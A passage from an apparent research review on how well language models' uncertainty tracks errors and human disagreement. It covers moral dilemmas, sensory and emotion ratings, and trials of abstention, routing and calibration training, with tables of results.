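Moral judgements are a harder case because raters may disagree about which principles matter as well as how to apply them. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi et al., 2023), an early large survey, gave 28 models 687 clear scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones, each with two possible actions. The clear scenarios included whether a driver should slow down for a pedestrian, and the ambiguous ones included whether to help a terminally ill mother die at her request.

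The researchers asked each question in three wordings and with the actions in both orders, then measured answer-level entropy. Varying the question helps show where uncertainty comes from. If a model always picks one action in three of the six versions and the other action in the remaining three, its overall entropy is 1 bit, but its entropy within each version is zero. This model is sensitive to wording or order rather than undecided. Some of OpenAI's smallest models behaved roughly this way on the clear scenarios.

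Most models chose the commonsense action in clear scenarios and were uncertain in ambiguous ones. But several models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, usually favored one action clearly even in the ambiguous scenarios, with an average entropy equal to that of roughly an 80/20 split. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that preference training caused this. Most of these models were also large commercial systems, so the comparison could not show whether preference training was the cause.

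*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reused the scenarios and again found that models were more uncertain on the ambiguous ones. Their answers to these scenarios also became much less consistent when the type of question changed. Neither result shows whether models are uncertain where people disagree, because Scherrer and colleagues did not measure how people divided on the ambiguous scenarios. They wrote 100 of them and generated the rest with a language model.

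Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, paired 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum with an average of 32 human judgements each. They compared the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of repeated answers in which a model did. The two shares were close when commenters largely agreed. For GPT models, the average gap was 0.25 overall and about 0.34 when commenters were almost evenly split. In those cases, even the best models often gave the same judgement nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

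This supports the suspicion that models are too decisive about contested moral questions, but the comparison is imperfect. Forum commenters are not a representative sample, and they can read one another's replies before judging. The models also responded to dilemmas rewritten to reduce the risk of memorised answers, while the commenters had judged the original posts.

Individual people may also be undecided, which a split between two answers cannot show. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how people and models allocate scarce organs and found that models expressed indecision far less often.

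### Careless labels and real differences of view

One objection to using raters' distributions is that some disagreement comes from carelessness, so a model that matched it would copy mistakes. Careless labels can also make a well-calibrated model look overconfident, as random grading errors do on factual questions.

One remedy is to count an item as contested only if at least two raters disagree with the majority, as Ni and colleagues did for their contested sets. They also kept only items with more than three labels. If five raters each make an independent mistake 5% of the time on a clear item with two options, at least one will be wrong on 23% of such items, but two or more will be wrong on only about 2%. The rule works less well if several raters make the same mistake on a confusing item.

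Another way to check whether disagreement is systematic is to test whether a model can predict it from the text, since purely random slips are unpredictable. Ni and colleagues trained a small model on raters' labels, and it predicted disagreement about hate speech with a correlation of 0.55, so much of that disagreement was systematic. For chatbot responses, the small model's correlation was only 0.02, but the best of the large models reached 0.23 with step-by-step prompting, so that disagreement was not all random either. Predictable disagreement can still include errors if difficult wording makes people misread a text.

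Asking raters for their reasons gives more direct evidence. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four raters label 500 natural language inference items and explain each label. The raters then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations was valid, making 7,732 judgements in total. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), this second round took place two months later, under blinded conditions. A rater who rejects their own earlier explanation probably made a mistake. If they still accept it but others do not, it is more likely that the raters interpreted the item differently. GPT-4 was the best automatic method for finding the errors, but it did worse than people.

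Other researchers remove disputed items. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reused the ambiguous scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues, but kept only those for which annotators agreed that exactly one action broke the relevant moral rule. This gives cleaner labels but would defeat the purpose of a test of uncertainty, because some of the removed scenarios may be ones on which people have good reasons to differ.

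Baan and colleagues acknowledge that even careful labelling can combine the judgements of groups with different standards. A 60/40 split could come from two groups that each agree completely among themselves. A model that gave the majority answer a probability of 60% would match the raters as a whole but neither group.

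## Comparisons with human reports of sensation and emotion

For questions about experience, researchers use what people report sensing or feeling as the correct answer. Participants rate words, stimuli or situations on a numerical scale, and researchers give a model the same items and scale. The usual score is the correlation between the model's ratings and the average human rating. This measures agreement rather than calibration, and constant errors, such as rating every item two points too high, don't affect it.

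### Ratings of words and stimuli

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini with two large collections of human ratings. In one, 829 people rated words for general qualities such as pleasantness, excitement and concreteness. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a concept through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five body parts. The sensory and movement comparisons covered 4,442 words.

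Agreement with people's ratings was highest for the general qualities, lower for the senses and lowest for movement. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions. Xu and colleagues also compared each model with individual people, using the agreement between two people as the benchmark. GPT-4 fell significantly short of this benchmark on none of the seven general qualities, two of the six senses and three of the five body parts. The other three models fell short on every sense and every body part.

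Agreement between people is a lenient benchmark because individual ratings are noisy. Suppose two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.49 because each adds random noise to a shared view. A model whose ratings matched the shared view exactly would have a correlation of 0.70 with each of them. A model can therefore agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still be far from the shared view.

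The wording of the request also matters. When asked how much they experience a word through the senses, the models replied that they have no body. The researchers then asked how much "human beings" experience it, which turns a question about experience into a factual question about people.

Language models seem able to predict human judgements for some senses from text alone. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) had three GPT models rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli from written descriptions, such as computer codes for colours. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples, and the researchers averaged ten model ratings per pair. The correlations with human judgements reached 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality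 that distinguishes a violin from a trumpet.

The models cannot have memorised the human data on pitch and consonants, because those data were new. For these two, the researchers also measured how well two halves of the human group agreed, and found correlations of 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants. The models' lower score for consonants may therefore come partly from noise in the human ratings. Another likely reason for the differences is that a model can estimate similarity from the numerical scales for pitch, loudness and colour, while flavours and instruments have no such scale.

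Newer models have closed much of the sensory gap. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) had 21 models rate how strongly they relate 751 nouns to 14 dimensions, including colour, taste, emotion and self-motion. The table gives correlations with human ratings for some of the models.

| Model | Senses | Movement | Emotion and thought | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
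| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Sensory ratings improved greatly with model size, but movement ratings did not. A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters did much better on movement than the three large commercial models, so the lack of a body cannot fully explain the commercial models' low scores. Movement was measured with a single question, so the result may depend on how each model interpreted it.

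The models could rate how emotional a word is when asked, but they agreed with people much less when they chose what to mention about a word. Chlapanis and colleagues gave models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties of each. The researchers sorted the properties into four categories (senses and movement, feelings and internal states, social content, and verbal associations) and compared each word's mix of categories with people's. The best model had an average correlation of 0.38 with people, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Feelings and internal states made up 32.5% of people's properties but only 13.5% of GPT-5.4's and 7.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The original words were German and the models saw English translations, which may have lowered agreement, but a second experiment with other words and categories gave similar results.

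### Social emotions in three countries

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier survey of 198 European Americans, 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans to test whether models reproduce cultural differences in how people express emotion. Participants imagined doing well in an exam, doing badly in one, and hearing good or bad news about friends or family. For each situation, they rated how strongly they would express each of 12 emotions, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very strongly).

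Eight of these were social emotions. Engaging emotions, such as friendly feelings and guilt, strengthen ties with other people. Disengaging emotions, such as pride and anger, express individuality. The Mexicans and Chileans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, while the European Americans did the reverse.

Six models, including DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 32B, answered as a persona from each country. The American persona was "a white American person" born and living in the United States. The Mexican and Chilean prompts were in Spanish, as in the human survey. Each model answered every combination of persona, situation and emotion 190 times, giving 164,160 answers in all.

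In all six models, the American persona expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, the opposite of what Americans reported. In five of them, it also expressed engaging emotions more strongly than the Latin American personas did, which reversed the human pattern too. The researchers gave each model a point for every human pattern it reproduced and subtracted one for every pattern it reversed. Across eight patterns, the models scored only 1 to 4.

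To measure the spread of answers, Bhattacharyya and colleagues converted entropy into an effective number of answers:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of answers that gave rating i. N is 1 if every answer is the same and 6 if all six ratings are equally common. If 60% of answers are a 5, 30% a 4 and 10% a 6, the entropy is 0.90 nats and N is about 2.5, although three ratings appear. The table gives averages over emotions and, for the models, over all six models.

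| Country | Models | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.79 | 4.94 | 2.15 |
| Mexico | 3.30 | 5.26 | 1.96 |
| Chile | 3.23 | 5.26 | 2.03 |

Models' answers were much more concentrated than people's, as they are in value surveys. In some cases they did not vary at all. For example, after the American persona did badly in an exam, every model gave the same rating for all the positive emotions in all of its runs.

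The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the human figures describe about 200 different people per country, while each model played one briefly described person and answered 190 times. A real person who answered the same question 190 times would probably also keep giving the same one or two ratings. A fairer test would vary the persona's age, temperament and circumstances, or ask the model to estimate the distribution of answers in each country.

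That objection does not explain why the models resembled one another. On average, two models' ratings correlated at 0.72, while a model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.47. Models from different developers therefore share patterns that people do not, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. Chlapanis and colleagues found the same with abstract nouns, where the pooled answers of all 21 models correlated with people's at only 0.39.

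Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried three changes to the procedure, one of which was raising the temperature. This had little effect on the spread for most models, but the temperature increases were small and the GPT model could only be run at its default temperature. Qwen's answers for the American persona became far more varied, with N rising by 3.4, but its overall score fell from 4 to 1.

Using English for the Mexican and Chilean personas raised all six models' scores, for example from 2 to 6 for Gemini. In a third test, the models chose between two emotions or two personas instead of rating each separately. Most correctly picked Latin Americans as more expressive overall, but five of the six still favoured engaging emotions for the American persona.

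### Missing experience, missing text or post-training

These gaps may arise because models have no bodily experience. The weak movement ratings in the study by Xu and colleagues fit this explanation, since people learn about movement partly by moving. The same study found that GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, improved most over GPT-3.5 on dimensions related to sight. But the two models differ in other ways, and other evidence for a benefit from images is weak. In Marjieh and colleagues' study, GPT-4's correlation rose by 0.15 for colour, about the same as for pitch and taste. Chlapanis and colleagues found that two Qwen models trained on images rated words less accurately than their text-only counterparts.

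A model can also give human-like ratings without having a body. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and movement ratings of words. They measured how much the model's ratings differed between each pair of words and correlated these differences with those in people's ratings. Training raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch sensory ratings alone also raised the correlation for English movement ratings, from 0.11 to 0.35. Some of the gain may come from learning to use the rating scale, because the original model's ratings for sight had a slightly negative correlation with people's, even though text often describes sight.

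The case for missing experience would be stronger if researchers trained two models on the same text, also gave one of them data from touch and movement, and found that only that model improved on ratings of touch and movement.

Alternatively, people may have the experience but seldom write about it. Xu and colleagues suggest this as another reason for the weak movement ratings, and the gains from training on human ratings are compatible with it. The results of Inoshita and colleagues on emotion in Reddit comments are also compatible with it. Models agreed with raters most on emotions that people name openly, such as gratitude and love, and least on those that readers must infer, such as approval and realisation. Across 28 categories, the correlation between how explicitly an emotion was worded and how well models matched the raters was 0.51. However, this measures how clear the comments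 were rather than how much training text described each emotion. A direct test would add written descriptions of rarely described experiences to a model's training. If agreement on those experiences then rose without any sensory data, missing text would be the better explanation.

Thin data coverage cannot be the only cause of the models' errors in the emotion study, because all six models misjudged European Americans, about whom there is plenty of text. The gap in spread was also widest for the American persona, but this is weaker evidence because the gap was only 0.12 to 0.19 wider than for the other two personas, and the prompts were in different languages. Qwen also used the equivalent of only one to two ratings for the American persona. Without Qwen, the average would be about 2.9 to 3.1 ratings, and the American gap would be about the same size as the reported gaps for Mexico and Chile.

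Post-training is a third possible cause, since it can narrow a model's answers. It could also explain why all six models exaggerated the difference between positive and negative engaging emotions, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that preference training rewards warmth and friendliness. Their study included no base models, but Chlapanis and colleagues compared two base models with their post-trained versions on the abstract nouns. With the same prompt, the base models came closer to people, at 0.41 against 0.37 for Gemma and 0.45 against 0.36 for Qwen, and mentioned feelings more often. Both versions were still far below the human level, so post-training accounts for only part of that gap. Giving the emotion survey to base models would test whether post-training also narrows the spread of answers there. If the base models' answers were nearly as varied as people's and became concentrated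 only after post-training, that would strongly support this explanation.

Errors in a model's average rating and the narrow spread of its ratings may also have different causes. Missing experience or missing text could easily make the average wrong. Neither explains the narrow spread, because a well-calibrated model that lacked information would spread its probability over several ratings. Post-training, or a prompt that describes only one person, is a more likely cause.

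### Does entropy predict error on these questions?

These studies mostly measure how closely a model's ratings agree with people's and how widely the model's ratings vary. None tests whether entropy predicts the model's error on experiential questions. Inoshita and colleagues came closest when they found a weak correlation between the entropy of models' emotion labels and how much raters disagreed about a comment, but such disagreement doesn't show which of the model's answers are wrong.

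Some evidence suggests that a model's probabilities contain useful information about human ratings. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, including five senses. The average of five sampled ratings had a correlation with human ratings 0.03 higher than that of a single rating at temperature zero, and the correlation improved in every model and on every scale. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) similarly found that weighting GPT-4o's possible ratings by their probabilities worked slightly better than taking the most likely one. Both results concern the accuracy of the estimates, which averaging can improve even if the spread of the ratings does not predict error.

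Entropy would also miss errors that a model repeats, as it does on factual questions. Kriegmair and Wulff found that 17% of the variation in ratings came from stable differences in how particular models rated particular words. When two models consistently give a word different ratings, at least one must differ from the human average.

A direct test would need little new data. For each word, researchers could compare the spread of a model's sampled ratings with the gap between its average rating and the human average. The ratings that Kriegmair and Wulff collected would allow a rough version, with only five samples per word. The prompt would have to ask for the average human rating, because if the model answered as one member of a varied population, a wide spread could be correct.

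## Trials that act on the uncertainty signal

Most of the studies so far measured how well a signal predicts errors or disagreement, which does not show whether acting on it helps. A system can withhold an uncertain answer, try again or pass the question to a stronger model. Developers can train a model on the signal, and people can use it to decide how much to trust an answer. Researchers have tried all of these uses, mostly on questions with an answer key.

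### Withholding or redoing unstable answers

The simplest policy is to answer only when repeated samples agree. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested this policy on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model received 50 arithmetic word problems, 50 MMLU exam questions and 30 instructions with a constraint that software can check, such as writing a sentence without digits. The researchers drew five answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.7, took the most common one as the final answer and computed the entropy.

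All five answers agreed in 421 of the 520 cases, and the final answer was wrong in 9.5% of them. It was wrong in 61.6% of the other 99 cases. Answering only when all five agreed would raise accuracy from about 81% to 90.5%, but would withhold 38 correct answers, 9% of all correct ones.

Arana and colleagues found the same results at every threshold up to 0.5 and concluded that the policy needs no careful tuning. The results were the same because the smallest possible disagreement among five answers, four against one, has an entropy of 0.50 nats, so every lower threshold lets through only unanimous answers. A threshold of 0.6 also let through the four-to-one splits, which raised the share of prompts answered to 94% and lowered accuracy to 84%. These figures imply that the majority answer was right in fewer than half of the four-to-one cases.

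The signal's AUROC was 0.66 on exam questions, 0.68 on arithmetic and 0.96 on constraints. The 0.96 is weak evidence for entropy because the researchers counted all outputs that met the constraint as one answer and all that broke it as another. This grouping requires checking the constraint, and a system that can do that doesn't need to estimate the chance of an error.

In a second trial, the models tried again with step-by-step reasoning whenever the five answers disagreed. Accuracy rose to 92.3%, leaving 40 errors, which matches the number of errors that all five samples had shared. Redoing every answer used 29% more tokens and reportedly raised accuracy to 100%. That figure calls for caution because it requires perfect scores on exam questions where the four models had scored only 60% to 82%. Arana and colleagues acknowledge that the trial cannot separate the benefit of choosing the right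 prompts from that of step-by-step reasoning.

When the target error rate is low, a model that withholds uncertain answers can lose many correct ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28%, and the loss became negligible only at 0.95 or higher. They propose that models hedge uncertain answers instead of withholding them, which helps only if people respond sensibly to hedges.

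### Passing questions to a larger model

Routing saves computation by letting a small model answer the easy questions and sending the rest to a larger one. The uncertainty signal has to identify the errors that the larger model would correct, not just any error the small model makes.

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested this with pairs of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Each pair had a small model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and a larger one with 3 to 4 billion. The multiple-choice questions were in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. Confidence was the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answer letters. The table shows how well low confidence identified correctable errors, and how much accuracy improved over random selection when half the questions went to the larger model.

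| Task | Average AUROC for correctable errors | Gain over random choice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.510 | −1.0 to 1.1 |

Confidence was almost useless for the knowledge and reasoning questions. The small models got 63% to 86% wrong even in the fifth of these questions where they were most confident. The larger models also failed on most questions of this kind, but perfect routing would have reached 33% to 36% accuracy, while routing by confidence reached 20% to 25%. The models had to pick a letter without writing out their reasoning, so the result may not hold for systems that reason first.

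The policy also sent a larger share of questions to the larger model in some languages than in others. On average it sent 44% of the English questions, 51% of the Hindi ones, 52% of the Urdu ones and 53% of the Bangla ones. The gap between the highest and lowest shares reached 30 points for Qwen on reading comprehension. Giving every language the same quota raised average accuracy in English by 1.35 points and lowered it by 0.26 to 0.56 points in the other three. The original policy therefore put English at a disadvantage on average, although Bangla or Urdu received the fewest transfers in four of the nine combinations of task and model family.

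Sending a quarter of the questions to the larger model cut running time by 28% to 58% and energy use by 26% to 63%, compared with using the larger model alone. Sending half of them cut running time by only 1% to 32%, and one combination used slightly more energy than the larger model alone. Low-confidence questions can be unusually long, so processing them twice takes a lot of time and energy.

### Training a model to report its entropy

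Repeated sampling requires generating several answers per question. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained a model in three steps to output an uncertainty estimate directly.

The first step measures how much sampled answers differ. The researchers convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compute the similarity of every pair, and arrange the similarities in a table, rescaled so that its diagonal adds up to one. They then apply the entropy formula to the table's eigenvalues:

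S = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ

Two answers with a similarity of 0.6 give eigenvalues of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.50 nats. The entropy is zero for identical answers and 0.69 for two unrelated ones. Unlike semantic entropy, this method does not require sorting answers into groups.

The second step turns S into a probability of error with Platt scaling:

t = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aS + b)))

The researchers fit a and b to answers already marked right or wrong. If a were 2 and b were −1.5, an entropy of 0.50 would become a 38% chance of error.

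In the third step, the model sees a question with its own earlier answer, writes a sentence or two about why the answer might be right or wrong, and states a probability of error, u. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for coming close to the target:

reward = 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|)

If the target is 0.38, stating 0.10 scores 0.72, and stating any value within 0.05 of the target scores the maximum of 0.95. The training changes only a small set of additional weights, which the system can switch on after the model has answered, so it does not affect the answers.

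Jenane and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 18,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. They tested it on 2,000 other questions and on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, which were not part of this training. For comparison, they trained a second version with a reward based on the Brier score, which uses right and wrong labels directly.

| Version | ECE, trivia and searches | AUROC | ECE, arithmetic | AUROC |
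|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| Original model, with reflection | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy reward | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The entropy reward gave much better calibration, especially on arithmetic, but ranked answers no better than the Brier reward. This may be partly because entropy is low for errors the model repeats, so training on it teaches the model to be confident about them. A reward based on correctness penalises that confidence.

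All three test sets have answer keys, and the method's second step also relies on one. There would be no labels for fitting the curve on a question such as whether voting should be compulsory. Reusing the curve from trivia would teach the model to report a high chance of error simply because its answers varied.

### Making wrong answers vary

Another kind of training is meant to expose repeated errors. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) sampled ten answers to each question from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On one set of questions, about 12% of the model's wrong answers were identical every time. They therefore trained models to vary their wording, expecting the answers to keep the same meaning when a model had learned the fact and to differ in meaning when it had not.

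The trial used two methods, separately and together. Supervised fine-tuning paired each question with several wordings of the correct answer. DPO trained the model to prefer a list of varied wordings over a list of near-copies. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy, averaged over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three question sets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and NQ-Open (Google searches).

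| Training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.712 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.736 |
| Varied fine-tuning | 0.749 |
| Varied DPO | 0.746 |
| Varied fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.761 |

About half of the largest gain also appeared with ordinary fine-tuning, so variety accounts for only part of it. Still, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers, varied fine-tuning left fewer wrong answers undetected. On NQ-Open, the undetected share was 19.0%, down from 33.7% without the training, and on SQuAD it was 22.4%, down from 30.3%.

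Li and colleagues describe accuracy as generally stable, but on TriviaQA, varied fine-tuning lowered it from 69% to 61% for the Llama model and from 59% to 52% for a Qwen model. A user would get better warnings, but from a less accurate model. DPO alone avoided this drop in accuracy.

These tests also relied on answer keys. The researchers attribute weaker results on NQ-Open to questions with several valid answers, which are a known problem for semantic entropy. Training a model to give more varied answers could make that problem worse.

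### Abstaining where raters would disagree

For subjective tasks, a system can compare its confidence with the predicted disagreement among people. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that does this with two models. One assigns probabilities to labels such as "hateful", and the other estimates how raters would split across those labels. The system answers if the two distributions are close and abstains if they are far apart.

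If the first model gives "hateful" a probability of 95% and the second predicts a 60/40 split, the total variation distance is 0.35 and the system may abstain. Distance alone fails when both distributions are 50/50, because the distance is zero even though no label is clearly right. Most of the best versions therefore add the first model's entropy to the distance.

To estimate disagreement about hate speech, the researchers trained a small network to imitate each of 24 raters who had labelled more than 2,000 texts, then combined the predictions. For natural language inference, they trained one network on items with 100 labels each. They compared both systems with a simple rule that abstains when the first model's top probability is low.

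The method did not change the first model's labels, so any gain in accuracy came from leaving items out. On hate speech, Crowd-Calibrator had almost no advantage over the simple rule. When both abstained often enough that their remaining answers matched the majority label 90% of the time, Crowd-Calibrator answered 69.8% of items and the simple rule answered 69.3%. On inference, they answered about 36% and 8%, although the test had only 312 items.

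On new collections, AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.82 for a set of test cases designed to expose weaknesses in hate-speech detectors, but by 0.05 or less for two other hate-speech collections. Khurana and colleagues selected the group of raters that worked best for each of these collections, so the gains are probably somewhat optimistic. A new task would also need either many labels per item or many labels from each rater, which few subjective datasets have.

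### Training confidence to follow the raters

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, instead trained a single model to give a label, a reason and a confidence score that matches how the raters split. They tested it on sarcasm, positive or negative emotion, and offensive language, with three to six raters per text.

In the first phase, the model learns from example outputs. Texts on which raters agree count more towards learning the label, and disputed texts count more towards learning to explain why people might differ. GPT-4o wrote the example reasons. In the second phase, reinforcement learning rewards good reasons and also adds

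1 − |p − h|

where p is the probability the model's output implies for a label and h is the share of raters who chose it. Suppose 60% of raters call a post offensive. A model that answers "offensive" with 90% confidence earns 0.70. One that answers "not offensive" with 55% confidence implies a 45% chance of "offensive" and earns 0.85, so this part of the reward can favour a cautious minority label over an overconfident majority one.

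The table shows results for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. The gap is the average difference between p and h.

| Training | Sarcasm: accuracy, gap | Emotion: accuracy, gap | Offensiveness: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5%, 0.423 | 76.9%, 0.235 | 67.5%, 0.269 |
| Majority labels only | 84.4%, 0.216 | 82.6%, 0.246 | 81.7%, 0.196 |
| Labels, reasons and confidence | 84.0%, 0.158 | 82.4%, 0.156 | 80.4%, 0.173 |
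| Full method | 85.6%, 0.146 | 83.8%, 0.147 | 83.6%, 0.160 |

The full method was one to two points more accurate than training on majority labels, and a Llama model showed similar results. Most of the reduction in the gap came from including reasons and confidence in the training examples, and the more elaborate steps added less. With so few raters, even a perfect model would have a gap on these tests.

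Lu and colleagues also report that the correlation between p and h rose to between 0.70 and 0.77. These correlations partly reflect accuracy, since a model that usually picks the majority label will score well even if its confidence is no lower on disputed texts. Correlating the model's confidence with the size of the majority would test more directly whether its confidence tracks disagreement.

The skill transferred only in part. After training on emotion, the model's gap on sarcasm was 0.301, smaller than the untrained model's 0.423 but about twice the gap after training on sarcasm. Of the training and abstention trials described here, only these two studies used human disagreement as a guide, and both covered labelling tasks rather than open questions about opinions or experience.

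### What people do with a model's confidence

A good signal may still fail to reach the person reading the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured this in experiments with 301 participants in the United States, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*). Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and a GPT-4o model answered trivia.

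The models' own probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60 and were mostly too high on the exam questions. Participants who rated their knowledge of a subject more highly were no better at judging the answers.

The researchers then varied the explanations. Participants trusted answers that began with "I am not sure" less than those that began with "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them spot errors. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This result came from reanalyzing existing responses, not from testing a system that chooses its wording. All participants were also native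 English speakers, and people read hedges differently in other languages.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model's answers but did not make their own answers more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful is not enough to find a better one. On the exam questions, where participants also chose an answer themselves, they followed the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They could have gained more if they had been able to look things up.

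Other experiments also found that showing uncertainty can change people's behaviour without improving their decisions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but not detect its errors better. When it was marked on the relations between pieces of information, they clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches, perhaps because the checking seemed to have been done already. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made people accept fewer answers overall but did not make people more accurate. However, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

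### Searching, asking or presenting several views

A person or system that responds well to uncertainty still has to know which action to take. Suppose a model's answers split evenly between two possibilities, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the question is when a bridge opened, the model should look up the date. If someone asks for "the capital of this country", it should ask which country they mean. If the question is whether voting should be compulsory, it should set out the main views. If the request is to name a princess in *Frozen*, either answer will do. The entropy is the same in all four cases, so it isn't enough to determine which action is right.

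Yona and colleagues similarly point out that the hedges "It depends on what you meant" and "I do not recall" express different kinds of uncertainty, and that a model cannot choose between them from a single confidence score. The table pairs each action with evidence that could support it.

| Action | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| Look it up | Answers disagree on a clear question with one right answer |
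| Ask what was meant | Answers change when the question includes a missing detail |
| Present several views | Surveys or a model of raters predict disagreement among people |
| Give any valid answer | The model produces the same complete list each time |

Entropy or stated confidence is most useful for the first action, once something else has established the type of question. Yona and colleagues argue that a model's uncertainty should control when it searches, because agents that ignore it waste searches on facts they could already supply. But a search triggered by disagreement among a model's answers will miss errors that the model repeats, so a system may also need to search whenever a mistake would have serious consequences, even when the model's confidence is high.

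The second action requires the system to test different readings of the question, since a model that always assumes the same country will look certain. Attempts to identify the source of uncertainty in this way have had modest success. The third action requires information about people that repeated answers from one model do not provide. Crowd-Calibrator and the method of Lu and colleagues learn this information from raters, but only for tasks like the ones they were trained on.

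None of these trials tested a system that chooses among all the actions. A suitable test would mix questions of known types and score whether the system searched, asked or presented several views when it should have. Because the correct action can be clear even when the correct opinion is not, the test could include opinion questions without an answer key.
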